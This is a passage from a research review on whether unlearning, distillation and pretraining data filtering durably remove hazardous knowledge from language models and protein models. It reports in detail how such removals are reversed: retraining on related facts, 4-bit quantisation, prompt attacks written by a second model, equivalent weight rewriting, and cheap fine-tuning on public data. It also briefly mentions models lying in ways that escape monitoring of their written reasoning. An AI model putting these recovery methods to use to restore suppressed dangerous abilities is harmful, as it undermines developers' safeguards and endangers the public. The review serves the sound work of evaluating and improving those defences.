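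They count a fact as removed only if nothing about it can be learned from the unlearned model's weights. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then unlearned the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between that world and ours. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the unlearned model's weights and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from the other. High accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining proves that the information is still in the weights, but accuracy only estimates the mutual information from below, because retraining may fail to recover information that is there.

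Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 60% and guessing gives 25%, a ratio of 88% means a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten answers.

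They also checked the test on a model that they knew still held the knowledge. They taught it invented people's birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the layers that held the knowledge unchanged. Accuracy on the birthdays was 35% after unlearning and quickly returned to 83% with retraining. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so the retraining recovered knowledge the first model still had rather than teaching it the birthdays again.

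The one clear success for unlearning also involved the invented birthdays. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned them into a model in the normal way and then unlearned them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery ratio stayed below 35%. Accuracy was therefore also below 35%, hardly better than that of a model that had never known the birthdays. RMU failed here too. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays superficially, which would make them easy to remove. If so, the birthdays were in a wrapper like the one Jain described, but here the wrapper is the unwanted part. There was only one such dataset, and its facts were random as well as recently learned, so the timing may not fully explain the result.

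A method could pass this test without removing the facts if it hid each one by a separate mechanism, because reviving some would not revive the rest. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into hundreds of unrelated pieces.

### Looking inside, and asking differently

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) looked for the hidden knowledge directly. They examined public models that other groups had unlearned on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

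*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D, which looks like guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning. The other nine did not show this pattern, but that is only weak evidence that they had lost the knowledge.

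In some of the unlearned models, including the ones that looked most successful on the letter test, any text about computer security disrupted the model's computation and so hid the answers. In others, including those treated with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed near the output. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some right answers to first place. Two further methods had shifted activations along a single direction. Deleting a direction can also suppress a behaviour, but here it raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

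Recovery need not involve changing the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tried to recover forgotten facts with prompts alone. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the biographies of 200 fictional authors, then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Two methods left the weights unchanged and added to the prompt instead. ICUL adds examples with wrong answers, and SPUL adds learned vectors in place of words. The four that changed the weights were NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), RMU, and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers).

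On plain questions, changing the weights worked much better than prompting. Gupta and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its behaviour resembled that of a model never trained on text about the authors to be forgotten. With 20 such authors, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.94 and 0.99 and RMU scored 0.58, while neither prompt method scored above 0.006. This is one of the few direct comparisons of interventions at two depths on the same model and the same facts.

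Most of their advantage disappeared when Gupta and colleagues had a second language model write and revise prompts to extract 40 facts about two authors the models had been trained to forget. They did not attack the prompt methods, which had already failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model that had not unlearned anything.

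These rates probably overstate how much the models retained. The threshold is low, and when a person checked ten of the verdicts, three were wrong, two of them because the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. The comparison also lacks a model that was not trained on the biographies, which could score well by guessing. For example, the paper's showcase prompt recovers the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City, an answer his name suggests. Deeb and Roger's result for birthdays suggests that fine-tuned facts like these should be among the easier ones to remove. The study shows that good scores on plain questions do not guarantee resistance to hostile ones, but without an untrained model for comparison, it cannot show how much of the remaining 70 or 80% is memory.

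### Why so little work is enough

Recovery is easy partly because the treated model is so close to the original. Unlearning uses a tiny fraction of the pretraining data and changes the weights only slightly, and the retain term discourages larger changes. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues confine the whole change to small add-on matrices with about 0.2% as many weights as the model. They count it as a benefit that switching the add-on off restores the original. This is convenient for the developer, but if the add-on were published as a separate file, users could undo the removal in the same way.

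Unlearning can change a model's weights so little that quantisation, which stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory, undoes the change. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are available, and each weight moves to the nearest. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured this effect for unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Quantisation restored this knowledge without retraining, and without anyone having to know what the models had forgotten. People quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so this is a failure of persistence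 as well as of recoverability.

Later work supports the explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that unlearning by ordinary fine-tuning often changes the weights too little to survive 4-bit rounding, and that concentrating the change in add-on matrices preserves more of the unlearning. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that forgetting depends on a few directions in which even slightly disturbing the weights has a large effect.

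However, rounding does not undo every method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares several at 4 bits. On one of its four measures of remembered text, SimNPO's score rose from 0 to 71, against 94 for the untreated model at the same precision. RMU's scores fell on all four. The unlearning method in *KUDA* also held at both 8 and 4 bits. But Deeb and Roger reversed RMU by retraining, so a removal can be large enough to survive rounding and still be easy to undo.

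Xiao and colleagues offer a reason that does not depend on size. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent and the other methods they examined mostly changed the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change in the minor directions.

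Their theoretical account, which simplifies the network to a linear system, predicts that after T steps of relearning the share of the change reversed along a direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose that cσ²T has reached 3 for a dominant direction, so that relearning has reversed 95% of the change there. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance the exponent is 0.03, and relearning has reversed only 3%. Training examples all push along the directions they have in common, so those recover first, even when the examples concern different facts. This would also explain why retraining on 628 facts restores 157 others.

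If the theory is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the dominant directions. Xiao and colleagues tested two ways to avoid them, using Deeb and Roger's split between retrained and held-out facts. Their own technique, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, CIR, removes them from each weight update. The results below show the percentage of computer-security questions answered correctly.

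| Method | General knowledge | Forgotten topic, after unlearning | Forgotten topic, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

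Plain RMU lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12 points, and relearning reversed nearly all of its unlearning. The best combination barely lowered that score, and after relearning, accuracy on the unlearned material was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU by itself did little. The result is an exception to the pattern so far, in which the knowledge stays easy to recover after weight changes, but earlier defences have seemed effective until someone attacked them with different settings. Deeb and Roger searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths and fully recovered the accuracy of a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

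The order of training may matter too. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, the paper by Ji and colleagues that described the "rebound" towards pretraining, treats a language model as a compressed copy of everything it has trained on. It argues that further training therefore damages the model's fit to a small, late dataset far more than its fit to a huge, early one, potentially by orders of magnitude. In the paper's experiments, opposing training weakened fine-tuned behaviour quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was back near its pretrained state. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, so the problem may not fade with scale. The account also fits Deeb and Roger's results, in which facts from pretraining came back but most methods permanently removed birthdays learned in fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which even harmless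 fine-tuning on unrelated tasks eroded the removal.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

If an unlearned model is easy to reverse because its weights still contain the mechanisms behind the removed behaviour, a developer could transfer its remaining behaviour to a network with new weights. Lee and colleagues did this by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". They used one of three methods to make a model unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student learned the wanted abilities, and it relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

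The student was trained on unfiltered text that included the unwanted material. This does no harm if the teacher's predictions on that material carry little information, so a developer needs to label only enough text to unlearn the teacher, which was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering the data would have required labelling all of it. However, a poorly unlearned teacher produces a less robust student. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations, whereas a method that trains the model towards uniform guessing left 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was noticeably less resistant to relearning.

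Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation then restores the teacher's behaviour. More damage requires more repair and makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, which is what one would expect if closeness to the old weights were the source of the trouble. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing.

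Distillation is the strongest example of removing an ability after pretraining, but it is hard to place in an ordering by depth. The developer intervenes late and leaves the pretraining data alone, yet the removal lasts about as well as if the data had been filtered, because most or all of the student's weights never encoded the ability. This supports premise 2 and shows that developers can avoid leaving machinery behind without filtering.

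At 60 to 80% of the cost of retraining, UNDO would still be very expensive for a leading model. However, companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for those the only extra expense is unlearning the teacher first. UNDO came closest to matching data filtering in networks of about 100 million weights, on abilities that are easy to separate from what the network should keep, such as Korean and long division. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where that separation is much harder.

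## Knowledge the model was never taught: filtering the pretraining data

Data filtering aims to keep a model ignorant of a topic from the start. Such ignorance made Lee and colleagues' distilled students hard to reteach. Premise 3, that a deeper intervention leaves no machinery behind, is more likely to hold here than anywhere else. But even if the remaining text does not teach the topic, the model may learn it quickly once someone supplies the right material.

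### A model kept ignorant of dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included many scientific papers and worked questions. Their two-stage filter began with a list of 6,178 terms that another language model had extracted from papers on biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including about 92% of the web documents, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then screen the others and remove those it classified as being about the unwanted topics.

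The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents. The weak version did the same for the web text, but for the last 50 billion tokens it also used the classifier, which cleared about half of the flagged documents. Relying on the list alone discards a lot of harmless text. In one test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of those about the unwanted topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about them. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

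The models answered the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a test of their knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. Part of each score came from test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology, since three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions the scores were 43.2%, 34.7% and 33.9%, so filtering had removed about half of the margin over guessing. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

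O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the removed topics, making two passes that totalled about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. The team reports that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining.

The contrast was just as clear after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was not meant to restore the knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Premise 3 predicts this result, because harmless training can disrupt suppression and expose the knowledge a model still has, and a filtered model has little of that knowledge.

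O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the papers with false biology and added the results to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would resist correction better than no beliefs. This failed, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Ignorance does not guarantee slow learning

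Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later tested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form, which leaves its outputs unchanged, could shrink or even reverse the filtered model's advantage in short fine-tuning runs. How fast a model learns therefore depends on the form of its weights as well as on what it knows.

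A small example in the same paper shows why. Suppose a model with only two weights, a and b, receives an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs abx. The goal is to teach it to output x. The training loss is ½(ab − 1)², so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes a by −(ab − 1)b and b by −(ab − 1)a.

If the model starts with a = 0 and b = 1, it outputs 0 for every input, so its output carries no information about the right answer. The first step changes a by 1 and leaves b alone, which gives ab = 1, and the model has learned the task perfectly. A model that starts with a = 0 and b = 0 gives the same outputs, but both changes are zero at every step, so it can never learn the task by this method.

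The experiment on the real models is narrower than the theory. Rosati and colleagues ran 293 steps with one simple training algorithm and repeated each run three times, so they did not test whether the filtered model keeps an advantage over 10,000 steps. Rewriting the filtered model's weights let it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. On held-out questions, the rewritten model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the original filtered model. These results don't cast doubt on the ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues measured, but some of the resistance may come from the particular form in which they published the weights.

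### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to read.

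Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, because it disrupts how the models process the topic, wherever the facts come from. Here a shallower intervention protected against something that the deeper one did not. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

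How much this weakness matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. They also see a use for the weakness in closed models, since a provider could give trusted users a database of sensitive facts and withhold it from everyone else.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

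Dropping whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a topic, because a model can learn from two sentences about it in an otherwise harmless article. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens.

Researchers tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token in context, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" could be filtered without discarding the rest of the page. One version of the method, masking, left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, also replaced them with a blank marker, so that the model never saw them. Both reduced medical ability as much as filtering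 out whole documents did, while preserving more of the model's ability in biology.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered one would need about a thirtieth of the computing if the data had been filtered by document, and less than a seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

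Teaching the filtered model medicine afterwards is far easier than the figure of 7,000 suggests, since that figure describes how little the model learned from the filtered text. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Compared with a model treated with RMU, a model filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many tokens, one with masking needed 3 times as many, and one with removal needed 13 times as many. RMU had initially left its model much worse at medical text, but most of that effect disappeared almost at once.

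As the models grew, the fine-tuning compute needed for recovery fell as a share of pretraining compute. It fell for every method, including filtering, but fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning increased with model size.

Filtering a topic out of the pretraining data need not stop a model from learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model filtered by document refused both kinds of question at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish the kinds of text it has trained on from the kinds it has not.

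### Giving a topic weights of its own

Every filter makes mistakes, and any document it misses trains the whole network. Gradient routing methods allow for some mistakes and try to control where the network stores what it learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM.

The developer first reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the topic, only the reserved weights change. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the network in the ordinary way. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This procedure comes close to confining a behaviour to a known, removable part of the network,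 whereas a normal network has no discrete part for it.

Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The model took 350 steps to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on the full dataset, whereas a model treated with RMU took 50.

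SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU did not extend to filtering. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science also took 350 steps, and one trained without biology alone took 325. At any given level of general ability, though, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It needed about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

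SGTM's main benefit is that it tolerates missing labels. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The unlabelled text came to 144 million tokens, but after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes those weights. As the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the other weights.

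In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics at once, with a removable module for each. They scored a model by the share of ordinary training needed to make equally good predictions on the removed topics. When they labelled only half of the data, the score was 85% after filtering and 60% with their modules, so the models still learned much about those topics with either method. With complete labels, the modules closely matched filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights.

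These models were trained on the unwanted material, and the developer removed the resulting knowledge by editing the finished weights. By the definition of depth used here, that edit is no deeper than unlearning. It works better because pretraining had already concentrated most of the knowledge in weights that could be deleted.

### Training against a topic during pretraining

Filtering alone keeps a model from training on the unwanted topic. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained the model against it. They ranked a large collection of educational web pages by medical content and removed the most medical pages, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages, which made the model worse at predicting them.

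They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For models with about 1 billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million with DETER. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20 times as many at 1 billion.

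In the earlier comparison of efforts, *b* was the effort of building the machinery from nothing, and a filtered model seemed to set its highest possible value. Glarou and Jaggi's result changes that comparison by showing that a model can be harder to teach than one that merely lacks the knowledge. But they report that this model's advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions had disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning run, so some of the extra resistance may apply only to predicting medical prose.

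The results on timing fit poorly with the idea that earlier intervention lasts longer. Glarou and Jaggi compared models in which suppression began at different points in pretraining. They kept the number of suppression steps the same and adjusted the strength of suppression so that the damage to general ability was roughly equal. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery, as a multiple of the number needed after filtering alone.

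| Weights in the model | Suppression from the start | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

At every model size, suppression that began at 60% of pretraining was the hardest to undo. A late start puts the same number of suppression steps closer together, but spacing them that closely from the beginning did not have the same effect. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a network has not yet separated medicine from the subjects it shares features with, so suppression at that stage has less effect on medicine in particular. Starting early reduced resistance less in the largest model, which kept about 85% of it and preserved its other abilities better.

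RMU applied after pretraining added very little, so intervening later is evidently not always better. But RMU is a different method, and Glarou and Jaggi did not report the same gradient ascent applied only after pretraining. Their results therefore don't show how much of DETER's strength comes from its timing and how much from the ordinary training that continues around it.

### Why recovery took 0.1 million tokens in one study and hundreds of millions in another

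Medical knowledge filtered from the pretraining data seemed to come back after training on 0.10 million tokens, while filtered knowledge of biological threats resisted training on 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The Wikipedia experiment is a third case.

| Topic removed | Weights in the model | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens on the topic, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 6.9 billion | Exam questions | 305 million applied |
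| Biology | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 85–92 million to recover |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million to recover |

The largest and smallest figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training the model needed to reach a target. O'Brien and colleagues chose an amount of training in advance and reported how well the models withstood it.

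Answering exam questions is also harder than reaching a low loss on medical papers. The loss is the model's average error over every token, and many tokens depend more on how papers are written than on medical facts. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and phrasing from a small number of papers. To answer an exam question, it needs the particular fact and has to produce it in a format unlike the papers it trained on.

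In the medical experiment, the filtered model had a low target to match. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine mostly from educational web pages, so the filtered model could catch up on medical papers partly by adapting to how papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of article that the test used, and matching it took up to 92 million tokens. Model size cannot explain the difference between the experiments, because the Wikipedia model was only a quarter as large.

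The breadth of the filtered subject also matters. Medicine overlaps with biology and everyday life, so a model can still learn much of it from a filtered corpus, while the details of how a particular virus spreads appear in few places. O'Brien and colleagues' models had trained on far more text, so the gap shrinks from 3,000 times to about 110 when the two amounts are expressed as shares of pretraining tokens (about 0.0005% and 0.055%). Glarou and Jaggi also chose, for each model, the training settings that restored the loss fastest.

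None of these experiments shows how hard it is in general to undo a filter. Comparisons within one study are safer, but their results depend on how the methods were used. RMU did slightly better than filtering when Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of filtering, but worse when Rathi and Radford tested it as an alternative.

### Filtered protein models

Filtered-out knowledge looks easiest to recover where the missing data are public. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use such models to help design proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard.

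Maiwald and colleagues trained models of a common design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The strictest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They tested how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a protein touch when it folds.

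Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained on unfiltered data became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much on other proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60% for the second figure.

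Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-weight model, the most expensive case, took between 12 and 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. It used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Fine-tuning slightly worsened the models' predictions for other proteins, but much less than it improved their predictions for viral ones.

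They estimate that one full fine-tuning run against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model costs about 50 dollars. A defence that withstands 305 million tokens is therefore still cheap to attack for anyone who has the tokens. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their 10,000 steps are not many, but argue that the real obstacle is getting good data. WMDP's texts and questions reportedly cost over 200,000 dollars, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, however, are mostly in public databases. The protection that filtering gives thus depends heavily on whether an attacker can get the data the developer left out.

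Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering removes more from larger models, although Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models showed no such trend on medical exam questions. The results also differ on whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning tokens because they had more to catch up on, even though they learned faster. The number of tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models became nine times larger. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but they gave every model about half a million tokens, which is less relative to a larger model's training.

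The language-model studies trained larger models on more text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount, which may explain some of the disagreement. Several of the trends also rest on a single pretraining run at each size. The trends are weak grounds for predicting what would happen in a leading commercial model, which is much larger than any model in these studies.

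The topics are also stand-ins for dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and even O'Brien and colleagues used questions that are harmless in themselves. Knowing such facts, or predicting text about them, falls far short of being able to plan and carry out an attack. A larger model might also work out missing facts from the science that a filter leaves in place, which a test on a small model would not reveal. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered single questions without tools, while current models can search for a paper missing from their training data and read it.

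## Dispositions and habits: where removing data does less

Filtering works on scientific knowledge because a model cannot easily infer the missing facts from the remaining text. If it has read nothing about a virus, for example, it will have difficulty working out how the virus spreads. But many unwanted behaviours do not depend on particular documents. A model could learn flattery from letters, reviews and film scripts, and deleting the worst examples would leave many others. Premise 3, that a deeper intervention keeps the machinery from forming, is therefore weakest for propensities.

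### Precise facts and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise knowledge and propensities is partly about how many sources a behaviour has. To see why the number matters, suppose, as a simplification, that any one of *k* kinds of text is enough to teach a behaviour, and that a filter catches each kind with probability *q*, independently of the others. The behaviour fails to form only if the filter catches every kind, which has probability *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.9, this is 90% for one source but only 12% for twenty.

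Removing data also affects facts and dispositions differently. If a model lacks a fact, it has to guess or respond that it doesn't have the answer. But a model trained without any insults still has to answer a rude user in some tone, which it will take from the text it was trained on.

Real behaviours often mix knowledge and propensity. A filter can find slurs, but a model can also be hostile in ordinary words. Flattery is almost purely a propensity, since any model that can praise good work can praise bad work. Lying is similar, because a model that can state a fact can also deny it, but lying without getting caught may take specialised knowledge. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suggest that filtering could help here by removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. With a verbal tic, a developer can search for the word,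 but the problem is how often the model uses it. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal rather than to documents about goblins.

### Cleaner text without a safer model

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then gave the models the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Models with ordinary pretraining and models with safety-focused pretraining both then gave almost no harmful answers. Differences emerged when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, so the experiment tests whether safe behaviour persists through further training.

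| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All of it | 38.8% |
| Only the most harmless text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Keeping only the most harmless text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. Adding text helped. They had another language model rewrite harmful pages with added context. For example, a page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

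A rise of five percentage points is weak evidence that filtering does harm. But the filter clearly did not give the kind of protection O'Brien and colleagues had found for biology, so they ran their own tests on two of these models, one filtered and one not. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for about 1,200 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

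Circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining, did protect these models. This shallower method worked better than filtering, the deeper one, against compliance with harmful requests, whereas filtering had lasted far longer against biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues see this as evidence for their distinction between knowledge and propensities, but they warn that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

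Maini and colleagues also report a result that favours early intervention. They inserted a marker at random points in harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate it with harm, and the program could then avoid continuations likely to produce the marker. Models trained with the marker from pretraining answered about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only during instruction training. The 8% is also the figure for the full set of pretraining measures, so the rewritten and added texts may account for part of the gap. Either way, the early measures that worked here labelled or supplemented the harmful text rather than simply deleting it.

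### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They started from the fact that a network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measured a feature's "entanglement" as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as they added examples of it.

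When features are entangled, changing one disturbs the others. Suppose a toxicity direction d and a harmless feature's direction f have a cosine of *c*. Deleting d shortens f to √(1 − *c*²) of its original length. If *c* is 0.8, the harmless feature keeps 60% of its length, and if *c* is 0.4, it keeps about 92%. A model trained on more toxic text might represent toxicity more distinctly, so a developer could suppress it with less damage to other features.

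Li and colleagues tested this on models with about 1 billion weights. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, from 0% to 25% of the total. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups and others.

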